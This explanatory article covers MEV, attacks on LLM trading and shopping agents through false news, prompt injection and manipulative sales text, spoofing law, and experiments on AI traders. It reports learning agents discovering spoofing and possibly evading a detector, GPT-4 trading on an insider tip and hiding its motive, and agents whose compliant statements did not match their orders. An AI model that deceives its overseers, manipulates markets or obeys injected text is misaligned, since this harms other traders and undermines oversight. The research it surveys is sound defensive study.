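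CertiK traces the loss to the bot's assumption that a wrapper would use its whole approval. The bot neither checked this nor cancelled the unused part. Its operator hasn't explained why, but cost is a plausible reason, since every extra check uses gas and sandwich attackers keep only a few percent of what they take. It was also easy to see that the bot would risk large sums for tiny gains. The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that in May the bot had committed more than $1.14 million to sandwich a swap worth a few dollars by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

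Blockaid, which sells a transaction-screening service, says the service would have blocked the approvals because the firm had flagged the thief's contracts. That would have helped only if Blockaid had flagged them before the bot granted the large approvals, most of them in the last hour. Cancelling leftover approvals after every trade would have worked without anyone having to recognise the thief.

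Some reports put the loss at $15 million, including Antipov (2026), *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* ("The chief crypto-parasite has fallen into a trap"), which links to an account on X that used the bot's name. The Block found that the account had changed its username eight times and could not connect it to the bot. It also knew of no security firm that had traced more than about $7.5 million. The amounts in the final transaction support the lower figure, adding up to about $7.5 million at that day's prices. All of Ethereum's sandwich attackers together would need more than 12 years to earn $7.5 million at their early-2026 rate of about $50,000 a month.

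### Generative extractable value

A bot like jaredfromsubway.eth reads prices and balances, so the thief had to build the trap from those. A language-model agent also reads news, product descriptions and messages from other agents. In *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that software has made payments on its own for decades, and that one of the new dangers is attack through ordinary language.

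Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure*, propose a measure called generative extractable value (GEV) that covers both kinds of attack. GEV is the extra amount one party could gain, compared with honest participation, by controlling the order of transactions, the messages other agents read, and the information those agents retrieve.

Let V(σ) be the value that the party can expect to capture with strategy σ, before the cost of obtaining any control. Four sets of strategies are available, each containing the one before:

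- Σ₀: the party takes part honestly, and its messages contain only relevant facts.
- Σ₁: it can also control the order of transactions.
- Σ₂: it can also control the messages that other agents' models read.
- Σ₃: it can also control what those agents retrieve or otherwise receive as context.

Write Vᵢ for the supremum of V(σ) over Σᵢ, meaning the highest value that strategies in that set can reach or approach. Then

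GEV = V₃ − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂).

The first difference is the gain from ordering, which corresponds to ordinary MEV. The second is the additional gain from messages, and the third is the additional gain from context. None of these differences can be negative, because a party with more control can still use any strategy it had before.

The split between the three parts depends on the order in which the formula adds the attacker's powers. Suppose an attacker uses a false message to persuade an agent to make a large swap, and uses control over transaction order to sandwich it. The attacker would gain nothing from either power alone, but the formula attributes the whole gain to messages because it adds them second. The total is also hard to measure because nobody can test every possible message.

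### An auction in which every bid rises

Sun and colleagues illustrate the measure with a sealed-bid, second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder normally does best by bidding what the item is worth to it. In their model, a message can move an agent's bid up or down by at most δ, even though the facts stay the same.

Suppose that three agents bid for an item and the seller's message raises every bid by 5:

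| | True value | Bid without the message | Bid with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Agent B | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Agent C | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Price A pays | | 90 | 95 |

Agent A wins with or without the message, but the message earns the seller 5 more and cuts A's gain from 10 to 5. The seller doesn't need to know any agent's valuation or change the order of the bids, and the auction still follows its rules. GEV is therefore at least δ. If the message raised every bid by 15, A would pay 105 for an item it values at 100.

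The increases need to be equal only to keep the same winner. If the message raised every bid by a different amount, but always by at least 5, the seller would still gain at least 5.

Someone who knows the valuations and can send each agent a different message can also change who wins. If two agents value the item at 100 and 92, messages that lower the first bid by 5 and raise the second by 5 produce bids of 95 and 97. The item then goes to the agent that values it less, a loss of 8. Sun and colleagues prove that this loss can approach 2δ but never exceed it.

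They also say that messages can't shift an agent's bids if the agent fixes its valuation before reading them and commits in advance to a bidding rule that uses only a verified summary of the facts. The summary must be the same however the seller words those facts. The hard part is producing it, because someone has to decide which claims are relevant and check that they are true.

The auction result is mathematical. It assumes messages can shift bids by δ but doesn't measure how large δ is for real agents.

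### False news and a trading agent

Wang and Saxena tested how easily a stranger's posts could change an agent's trades. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, received price data and news about one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They recorded its normal decision, added a misleading text to the news, and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. No decision changed in 150 repeats without an attack.

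Misleading information succeeded in 62% of 3,750 runs, while prompt injection succeeded in 14% of 3,000. Prompt injection is text written to look like an instruction to the model, such as a demand to ignore its earlier orders. Some of the injected instructions were meant to misuse tools that the agent didn't have. Excluding those raises the success rate for injection to about 16%.

Two posts of about 30 words succeeded every time on all 15 stocks. One said that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other said that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Removing a named source or a "BREAKING" label could cut the success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same.

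Fake technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. When a fabricated event changed the decision, the agent moved in the direction the attacker intended 87% of the time.

A stronger model helped only against some attacks. GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators, but false factual claims still changed 93% of its decisions, and the reasoning model GPT-5 did no better. The attack success rate was still 74% when several agents debated the news, but fell to 9% when they passed their views to a single deciding agent.

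The agent was an easy target because it was a program of about 130 lines that treated news as evidence and could not check a report against another source. All the trades were simulated, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. But a better model alone may not solve the problem. Nothing in a plausible false report shows that it is false, so the agent needs a second source to check it against.

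Other experiments found smaller effects. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, which wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. Of these items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In *Adversarial News*, another experiment they review, researchers lowered annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points by altering a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text.

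### Sales text and a buying agent

Sellers can influence buying agents without faking any news. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged the businesses' agents and paid for a service. The researchers changed one business's description to include fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or instructions aimed at the customers' agents.

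The injected instructions often redirected every payment to the manipulative business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o or either of two smaller models. But agents on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost unaffected by any of the tactics.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used a more sensitive test. They showed a model two equivalent products, such as two pairs of headphones, and added one sentence of sales text to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point shows how much the sentence is worth to the seller.

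Across 113,472 trials, this method found differences that simple choice rates did not show. In six of the test conditions, the models chose the product with the added text at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price premium the text could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At a 21.4% premium, a model would choose a $121.40 product with the added text as often as an equivalent $100 product without it.

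Part of such a premium may be reasonable, because if 10,000 customers really did choose a product, that is some evidence of quality. But one of the largest premiums came from wording alone, when one product's text said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. These premiums are the closest measured counterpart to δ in the auction example, although choosing between two prices isn't the same as bidding.

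A competitor may be able to manipulate a trading agent without persuasive text. In *Market Signal Injection* (2026), one company influences the prices that a rival's agent sets by changing how market data appears to it, for example by reordering entries or rounding figures differently. The attack leaves the underlying market and the agent's instructions unchanged, but the company must be able to edit what the rival's agent reads.

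### Trading around a false message

False news most closely resembles a sandwich attack when the attacker also trades. Wang and Saxena describe an attacker who sells a stock short, posts bad news, and buys the stock back after the agents have sold. As in a sandwich, the attacker trades before and after the victims and profits from their effect on the price. But the attacker causes the victims' orders instead of finding them, so the attack doesn't require a mempool, a bundle or control over transaction order.

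As with a predicted order, the attacker doesn't have to succeed every time to profit. If a success earns 977 USDC and a failure costs 67, as in the earlier example, the average profit per attempt would be about 580 USDC at a 62% success rate and about 79 USDC at a 14% rate.

These averages again assume that nobody else moves the price in the meantime, and they use success rates from an experiment with stocks. In that experiment, each successful attack made the agent trade about $16,000 of its $20,000, far too little to affect a large company's share price. To affect it, an attacker would need to mislead many agents at once. If 10,000 agents reacted this way to the same post, they would trade about $160 million.

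A seller that misleads a buying agent profits from the sale itself, rather than from trades placed before and after the victim's. Speed can still matter, because sellers can benefit from the order in which messages arrive, although no block builder controls it. In *Magentic Marketplace*, agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, so a business could gain more by answering faster than by lowering its price.

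Private order flow, batch auctions and slippage tolerances do not stop an agent from acting on a false report, because they only protect orders the agent has already decided to place. A developer can instead limit the damage by capping the size of each trade and requiring a second, independent source before the agent acts on news.

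## What the law forbids and whom it can hold responsible

US law clearly forbids a broker from trading ahead of a client, but no US statute specifically forbids a searcher from sandwiching a stranger's public order. EU law is broader and depends less on the trader's intent. That matters for learning agents, because an agent may manipulate a market without anyone intending it to.

### The broker's duty

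A broker that front-runs a client breaks the duty of loyalty that every agent owes. An agent may not profit from a client's confidential information unless the client consents. US insider trading law can also apply, because it covers people who trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it.

In *The Key Neutrality of Baselayer Markets*, Grieve and Seira argued to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in April 2025 that MEV involves neither a breach of such a duty nor the misuse of non-public information. They wrote for Paradigm, an investment firm with a stake in Flashbots. Their argument works well for a searcher who reads the public mempool, but less well for a service that takes private orders and promises to protect them. If that service sold a searcher an early look at an order, it would be much like the disloyal broker. A builder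 that receives the order from the service is harder to classify, because it has the private information but may have promised the user nothing.

### Spoofing depends on intent

The US Commodity Exchange Act defines spoofing as making any bid or offer "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (quoted in Byrd 2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*). Traders usually do this to mislead others about supply or demand.

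Suppose a trader owns 1,000 units of an asset priced at $10.00 and bids for another 50,000 at $9.99. Other traders take this for strong demand and raise their own bids to $10.05. The trader sells the 1,000 units at that price, gains $50, and cancels the large bids. A second trader who placed the same bids and cancelled them because bad news had since arrived would have done nothing illegal. The two cases differ only in what the trader intended when bidding, which prosecutors usually have to infer from messages, program code or a repeated pattern.

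Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, reckless trading is not spoofing. The spoofing ban covers only trading on or under the rules of a registered market, such as a futures exchange, so it does not cover Uniswap. Even on a registered market, a sandwich attack would not fit the definition of spoofing, because the attacker wants both trades to execute.

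### United States v. Peraire-Bueno

The first US criminal prosecution over an Ethereum MEV exploit concerned an attack on sandwich bots. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two programmers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took about $25 million from the bots in April 2023. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, and Protos' *US indicts Ethereum validators for exploiting MEV trader* describe the alleged method:

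1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions. Sandwich bots responded with bundles that bought the same tokens first.
2. A block containing the bundles reached a relay, which was supposed to keep the contents hidden until the validator had committed to them. The brothers' validator signed a header, or summary of the block, with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
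3. The brothers took the block apart and built another. They let the bots' purchases go ahead but, instead of buying as the bait had suggested, sold the tokens to the bots at the higher price.

The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens. In one example from the trial, a bot had swapped $2.3 million in USDC for $8.25 worth of the token Shiba Inu. The bots' operators had relied on their bundles being indivisible, but only the builder and the relay guaranteed that. The ledger accepts each signed transaction separately, so anyone who saw a bundle's contents early and controlled the next block could split it.

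In May 2024 prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* alleges months of planning, shell companies and online searches for ways to launder the proceeds. Each count carried up to 20 years in prison.

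Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that could influence the recipient's decision. Prosecutors pointed to the bait and the false header, and also argued that every validator implicitly promises to be an honest one. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, objected that no law or regulation contained this promise, so the brothers had no fair warning that breaking it was a crime. Coin Center's *Amicus Brief in Support of Peraire-Bueno's Objections to "Honest Validator" Theory* argues that "honest" has a technical meaning on a blockchain: an honest validator follows the protocol's rules, which software can check whatever the validator's motives. The protocol had already automatically fined the brothers' validator for proposing two conflicting blocks, and Coin Center considered that penalty sufficient.

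The argument about fair warning is stronger than the argument about the fine. The protocol penalizes conflicting blocks to keep the ledger consistent, whether or not anyone loses money. Coin Center itself calls the penalty modest, and a modest fine can't deter anyone who stands to gain $25 million.

Judge Jessica Clarke refused to dismiss the case in July 2025 because she needed more facts to decide whether the brothers had had fair notice. At the trial that autumn, according to Blockworks' *Reasoning by analogy*, prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch" and the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball". Yona reports in *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers* that the brothers never denied what they had done, only that it was illegal. The two sides also disagreed about how the judge should describe intent to the jury. According to BeInCrypto,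 Clarke noted that the law did not require the brothers to have known their actions were illegal. After three days the jurors could not agree, and she declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges. Chowdhary quotes her finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay never read the fields, so they could not have deceived it. Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also wrote that the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentations and "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting ...".

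Fraud depends on whether the lie influenced the recipient. The zeros did help the brothers, because the network would reject a block with such a header, which left room for their own block, but that is not enough to make the lie fraud.

Clarke ordered the case closed, and the government can't appeal. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Martin Linen Supply*, it can't challenge an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked. Her ruling covers only whether the evidence supported these charges. She wrote that she was not deciding whether the conduct was right or whether it broke some other law, and she did not have to decide whether the bots' own sandwich attacks were legal.

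Clarke's reasoning gives little protection to people who lie to AI agents. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, misleading information often changed the trading agent's decision. The relay was also software, and she still asked whether the false data had changed what it did. This suggests, though it doesn't establish, that a lie told to a program can be material if the program acts on it.

Another prosecution in the same court also failed, partly for lack of a false statement. Avraham Eisenberg manipulated the price of a token called MNGO and borrowed over $100 million against his inflated position on the trading platform Mango Markets. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation, but in May 2025 the judge overturned the verdict. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), prosecutors had not proved a false statement for the wire fraud charge and had not tied the manipulative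 trading closely enough to New York. The second ground concerns only where the case could be tried, so the ruling does not make such trading lawful.

### Rules in the EU, the UK and the US

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has banned insider dealing and market manipulation in crypto-assets since 30 December 2024. The ban covers any token that trades on an EU platform or that someone has applied to list on one, and it applies to trades in that token wherever they take place. A swap of ether on Uniswap can therefore fall under the ban even though Uniswap's contracts have no operator in the usual sense.

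Article 91 defines manipulation largely by its result. It covers trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and those that set a price at an abnormal or artificial level. Traders can defend themselves by showing a legitimate reason. A sandwich attack arguably sets an artificial price, since the attacker raises the price just long enough for the victim to pay it. But the article doesn't mention sandwich attacks, and a searcher could reply that an AMM's price after a genuine purchase is the market price.

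MiCA's insider dealing rules make the same distinction as the broker's duty. Inside information must be non-public, and a mempool transaction is public. For those who execute orders for clients, however, a client's pending order can be inside information. Firms that professionally arrange or execute crypto trades must also watch for abuse and report suspicions, including about how the blockchain is working. ESMA's 2025 study of MEV supports a broad reading of these rules, since it states that front-running in the traditional sense can occur on a blockchain.

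The UK has legislated for similar bans but has not yet brought them into force. Its existing market abuse regulation covers financial instruments such as shares and bonds, but not ether. The Treasury's crypto-asset legislation, laid before Parliament in December 2025, sets the new regime to start on 25 October 2027. Until then, general fraud law applies, and like wire fraud, it fits deception better than it fits trading on an order that everyone could see.

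The US has no comparable statute for crypto-assets. Crypto research regulation lab's *Plan B Is Already Operational* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 the Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act, a bill on the structure of crypto markets. The CFTC can already pursue fraud and manipulation in commodities traded for immediate delivery, but it doesn't supervise those markets. It is now trying to stretch an existing law to gain more authority over crypto trading, according to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*.

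On 17 September, two days after the Senate vote, the SEC issued an order that lets certain venues trade tokenized stocks, which are shares in the form of blockchain tokens, through AMMs for five years. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) explains that the order exempts the venues from the legal definition of an exchange and some firms that supply liquidity from the definition of a dealer. Neither exemption removes the securities laws' bans on fraud and manipulation. The venues must set standards for who may take part. A sandwich attack on one of these venues would raise different legal questions from one on Uniswap, because the asset is a security and the trader has agreed to rules.

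### Manipulation or permitted play

*Miners as intermediaries*, a 2022 bulletin by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls MEV a form of market manipulation. It points out that whoever decides the order of a blockchain's transactions can do things that would be illegal in traditional markets, including sandwich trades, and suggests that these intermediaries may need new regulation.

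Coin Center takes nearly the opposite view, describing MEV as open competition within the protocol's rules and saying that exploiting ordinary users "may be detestable but is also not a crime". Grieve and Seira add that builders don't reorder transactions, because Ethereum has no official order of arrival. They are right about that, but victims usually object to the price they got. A defender of sandwiching can answer that the victim signed a transaction accepting that price. This is weak consent, since users set a slippage tolerance only to get their trades through, and many may not know that strangers can read it.

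The DeFi Education Fund's comparison with spoofing helps explain why the two camps disagree. Its brief notes that courts have treated spoofing on futures exchanges as fraud, but that traders there had agreed to rules requiring genuine orders. An order on such an exchange therefore implies a promise that the trader means to trade. Ethereum users make no such promise, so a deceptive order breaks no agreement. This is a defense against a charge of fraud, but not against a law like MiCA, which binds traders whether or not they agreed to anything.

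A third position distinguishes kinds of MEV by their effects. Grieve and Seira accept that some kinds impose costs on others, but defend arbitrage because it removes price discrepancies. They would rely on better technology to address the harmful kinds, and warn that regulation could disrupt a market that is correcting itself. Private order flow and order-flow auctions partly support this view, but users have to know about these services and choose them, and the people who lose most to sandwich attacks still trade through public pools.

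A regulator could use an AMM's formula to calculate what the victim would have received without the attacker. It could then forbid sandwich attacks, which worsen the victim's price, and permit arbitrage after the trade, which does not, without judging MEV as a whole.

### When nobody intended it

An agent trained only to make a profit may discover spoofing on its own, as one did in a simulation by Byrd. Its developer may never have thought of spoofing, and the agent has no intent that the law recognises. Byrd observes that a learning agent could plausibly spoof by accident, which a human can hardly do under the US definition, and that such spoofing may not currently be a violation.

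Fixed-rule bots raise this problem less often, because someone wrote the rule and the code is evidence of what they wanted. A language-model agent may leave a written plan to place orders and cancel them. The plan could show what the agent's operator would have learned from the logs, but it doesn't prove that the operator wanted it carried out.

How many operators the law could reach depends on the test it applies. Suppose an agent has spoofed a market and moved the price:

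| What the operator did | Intent | Recklessness | Duty of care | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to spoof | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Saw it spoofing and left it running | Probably liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Knew of the risk and never checked | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Took reasonable care but missed it | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

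Under the intent test, operators have a reason not to monitor their agents, since one who never reads the logs is less exposed to liability than one who does. A recklessness test removes much of that incentive, and US law already applies one to some offences. The CFTC's general rule against manipulative and deceptive schemes, Rule 180.1, covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, though prosecutors or regulators would still have to show that the agent's orders were deceptive.

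The law can also place duties on whoever deploys the agent. Byrd proposes codifying best practices for avoiding accidental spoofing. One candidate Byrd offers is to train a detector on examples of spoofing and cut the agent's reward when its behaviour resembles them. EU law already imposes a broader duty on investment firms that trade financial instruments by algorithm. Under the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, they must have controls to ensure that their systems can't be used in ways that break the market abuse rules. A regulator can act on missing controls without proving intent, or even that manipulation took place.

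Courts could develop a similar duty without new legislation. In its brief, Coin Center discusses *The T.J. Hooper*, in which a US appeals court held that barge operators should have carried working radios, although only some did so at the time. Coin Center argues that the case can't justify inventing rules for validators, because the rule that prosecutors wanted contradicted the industry's practice. Testing a trading agent for manipulation before connecting it to a market is more like carrying a radio, because careful firms can already do it and it contradicts no protocol. However, the case concerned civil negligence, so its reasoning would support claims for compensation rather than criminal charges.

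A test of effect, like much of MiCA's Article 91, covers the most conduct. Victims don't have to prove what happened inside a model or in its developer's mind. But the test may also catch honest traders, because market makers cancel most of their orders as prices change, and a cancelled order can mislead others even when it was genuine. The exception for legitimate reasons is meant to protect these traders, but it makes purpose relevant again. The operator of a learning agent would have to explain why a strategy that nobody wrote was legitimate.

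All of these tests require a defendant, but the trading address recorded on a blockchain doesn't identify the person who deployed the agent or the company that built the model. Regulated exchanges know their members, and the SEC's new venues will have to decide whom to admit. On an open network, a duty on deployers is easiest to enforce against companies that offer agents to the public under their own names, but most of those companies don't run sandwich bots.

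## Whether AI traders exploit others without being told to

Trading agents that learned only from profit have manipulated simulated markets without anyone telling them to. Some language-model agents have traded on an insider's tip or sold goods under false descriptions, but a recent model refused to design a spoofing strategy in each of a test's 240 rounds. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and very little of it concerns front-running.

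### A learning agent that discovered spoofing

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd placed a learning agent in a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. A thousand traded on private estimates of the share's value. The other ten were fast programs that predicted the next price movement from the balance of waiting buy and sell orders, so a false show of demand could mislead them.

The agent had six possible actions: buy immediately, offer to buy slightly below the current price, sell its shares, cancel its waiting offers, renew them, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It trained for ten simulated days, and Byrd then recorded its actions over another ten.

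To recognise spoofing, Byrd trained a detector on sequences of 20 orders and cancellations, some of them from a hand-written spoofing program, which bids to push the price up and cancels once it has sold. The detector scores a sequence from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). All amounts in the table are daily averages in dollars:

| Agent | Spoofing score | Agent's profit | Result of a typical order-book trader |
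|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing program | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning agent without waiting offers | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learning agent with all six actions | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| The same, with a penalty on its reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| The same, with suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

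The learning agent with all six actions scored almost as high as the program written to spoof and earned more. With other order sizes, it made between about $24,000 and $121,000 a day.

The agent could assemble spoofing from actions it was already allowed to take, namely placing waiting offers and cancelling them. When Byrd removed those actions, the agent couldn't spoof, but it earned less than 1% as much. Developers can't always remove them, since honest market makers place and cancel orders all day.

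The ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent collected less than 1% of that, and the rest went to the other thousand traders. Real firms would change their programs long before losing that much, but the simulated ones kept following the same rule, so we can learn little about real markets from the dollar amounts. The more useful result is that the agent found the strategy by trial and error alone.

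### What the penalty left in place

Byrd tried two ways of discouraging the agent. One reduced its reward for a profitable sale according to the detector's score Θ:

adjusted reward = reward · (1 − Θ).

A sale that earned $100 after a sequence with a score of 0.9 would count as only $10. The other method checked each possible action before the agent chose, and made the agent less likely to pick one that would complete a suspicious sequence.

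Both methods cut the average score to less than a tenth of its former level and the profit to about a third. They also eliminated rare, very large losses. Byrd suggests these losses occurred when another trader accepted one of the agent's fake bids.

The penalised agents may still have been manipulating the market in a way the detector missed. They earned about 50 times as much as the agent that couldn't place waiting offers, and a typical order-book trader lost almost 50 times as much to them. This suggests their waiting offers still misled other traders. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector can detect, and this detector was trained on a single hand-written strategy.

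The same reasoning applies to a sandwich attack. In the earlier example without a pool fee, a trader could earn 4,762 USDC from arbitrage after the victim's swap, or 5,714 USDC by also front-running the swap. An agent rewarded only for profit would learn to front-run as well. With Byrd's adjustment, arbitrage alone would be the better choice if the attack scored above about 0.17 and arbitrage scored zero. But the operator of a searching program would then earn 952 USDC less on that swap, and has no commercial reason to accept that.

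### Buying slowly and selling at once

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market where the agent can profit from its own effect on the price. A trade of v units moves the price permanently by

θ · v^δ, with δ = 0.1,

so a large trade moves it only slightly more than a small one. Buying one unit in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20θ. Selling all 20 units in one step lowers it by only about 1.35θ, and the seller is paid before this fall takes effect. Fast trading has an extra cost, which rises with the square of the trade size, so the strategy pays only if the position is small.

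The agent trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps each. It saw the time, its holdings and the price, but not the formula. By the end of training, it was buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last one.

The researchers compared it with a program that knew the form of the equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from simulated trades, and with an optimiser that knew everything. The table gives the average profit in units of 0.0001:

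| Volatility | Learning agent | Estimates from 500 orders | Estimates from 5,000 orders | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |
| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |

At the middle level of volatility, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit and did better than the program that had ten times as much data. At the lowest level, the program with 5,000 orders did better. At the highest level, no profit was distinguishable from luck in 1,000 test runs, not even that of the optimiser with full knowledge.

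The highest level is also the most realistic, because Tsaknaki and colleagues based it on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The middle level is less than a fifth as high. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can find this manipulation in a calm market, but not that the manipulation would be profitable in an ordinary one.

The design also pushed the agent towards manipulation. The agent had to finish with no holdings, and the price had no trend of its own, so the agent could not expect to profit honestly. The reward formula in the paper also credits the agent for the shares it buys, although a real purchase costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought everything back at the end. In this market, a strategy earns the same if its buys and sells are swapped, so both versions were profitable. The agent may simply have followed the immediate reward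 for trading in one direction, then reversed those trades because it had to finish with no holdings.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In the first, from 2016, researchers gave a learning agent a list of manipulative actions, such as spoofing, and let it learn when they were profitable. In the second, from 2020, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and varies the most successful strategies, produced a pump-and-dump strategy of buying an asset, driving up its price and selling to those who follow. The strategy worked in that simulation because other traders bought whatever was rising.

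### A broker's agent that could see client orders

*Examining Misbehavior of Artificial Intelligence Traders in Simulated Financial Markets*, a student project by Dasgupta at Bowdoin College, tested front-running directly. It simulated a brokerage firm with a learning agent that traded for the firm's own profit, and compared a version of the agent that could see clients' pending orders with one that could not. The version that saw the orders should have earned more if it had learned to front-run.

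The agent usually lost money when clients traded at random. Its results improved when clients traded on estimates of the share's value, but the two versions were indistinguishable.

Dasgupta did find several cases in which the agent with access traded just before a client's order in the same direction, but notes that this may be coincidence. Counting how often the agent without access did the same would help show whether it was. The project doesn't show whether learning agents front-run clients, since the agent may have been too weak to use the information. The four conditions for a profitable sandwich attack were also not all clearly present. The agent could see the orders, but it had no formula for their effect on the price and no bundle to guarantee the sequence of trades.

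### A trader that controls what a language model writes

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a learning agent influence the market through social-media posts as well as trades. At each step the agent produced one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another, from −1 to 1, for the mood of a post. A small language model, Meta's Llama 3.2, turned the mood number into text. A simulated trader read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall mood.

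The agent was told only to maximise its reward, not what the second number did. Its average daily profit across nine stocks rose from about $533 without posts to about $803 with them. Byrd concludes that the agent had learned to push the other trader in a profitable direction.

The size of the 50% gain is uncertain. Results for a single stock often varied by $2,000 or more from run to run, and there were only about 20 runs per stock in each condition, so part of the $270 difference could be luck. The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so that trader can't have paid for most of the gain. The rest came from recorded orders that the simulation replayed, which couldn't react. Byrd also measured the effect on the same hour of trading that the agent had trained on. In a separate test without posts, the agent's average profit fell from more than $500 on familiar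 data to $20 on new data.

The language model wrote posts in whatever mood the agent chose. Its prompt asked for a post by an opinionated analyst and included some recent orders, but nothing about the agent's own trades. Even a model that would refuse to help with a pump-and-dump would therefore have had no reason to refuse this request.

### An insider's tip

In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test of misconduct by a language-model trader. It had GPT-4 manage trades under pressure and gave it an insider's tip. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 used the tip more often than not and usually concealed its true motive from the manager. Even the strongest instruction against illegal trading did not quite eliminate the behaviour.

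This experiment resembles a broker's front-running more closely than any other experiment with language models, because the tip, like a client's order, was private information that the trader had no right to exploit. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and the more recent experiments described below included no such tip, so they don't show whether newer models would use one.

Ren and colleagues describe ReguSim, a 2026 simulator that records what an agent says separately from the orders it tries to place. Agents that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders. A language-model trader's statement that it follows the law is therefore weak evidence of how it trades.

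### Newer models with honest tasks

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, legitimate work in a simulated stock market. In some sessions the model had to buy 40 lots cheaply. In others it acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes, and the model made one decision a minute.

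Surveillance software checked for three patterns resembling spoofing and for self-trades, in which the model was both buyer and seller. Across 1,680 sessions, it found only self-trades. Without any controls on its orders, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku traded with itself in 3 of 240 sessions.

When a model bought from itself, it more likely did so through carelessness than on purpose. It might have offered to sell a share at 101, then later bid 102 without cancelling the offer. Traders sometimes buy from themselves deliberately to make a market look busy, but nothing in these tasks rewarded that.

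The absence of spoofing is encouraging but limited evidence. Only 600 of the sessions ran without controls. In the others, the controls blocked self-trades and rejected very large orders before they reached the market, which partly explains the lack of spoofing there. Even if the 600 sessions were independent, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.5%. The detector can also miss cases.

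The language models had far less chance to discover spoofing than Byrd's agent did. They made 12 decisions in a session and carried nothing over to the next, whereas his agent spent ten simulated days trying actions and learning to favor those that made money. A language model that doesn't spoof in 12 minutes may be following a norm or may not have looked for the opportunity.

### Refusals, and a search that needed no permission

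Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet 5.5 to play the attacker. They explained the market and the surveillance rules in the prompt, and asked for order schedules that would gain from moving the price without raising an alert. Sonnet declined in all 240 rounds, saying the request was for spoofing designed to evade surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers never reworded the prompt, so the 240 refusals amount to one repeated test.

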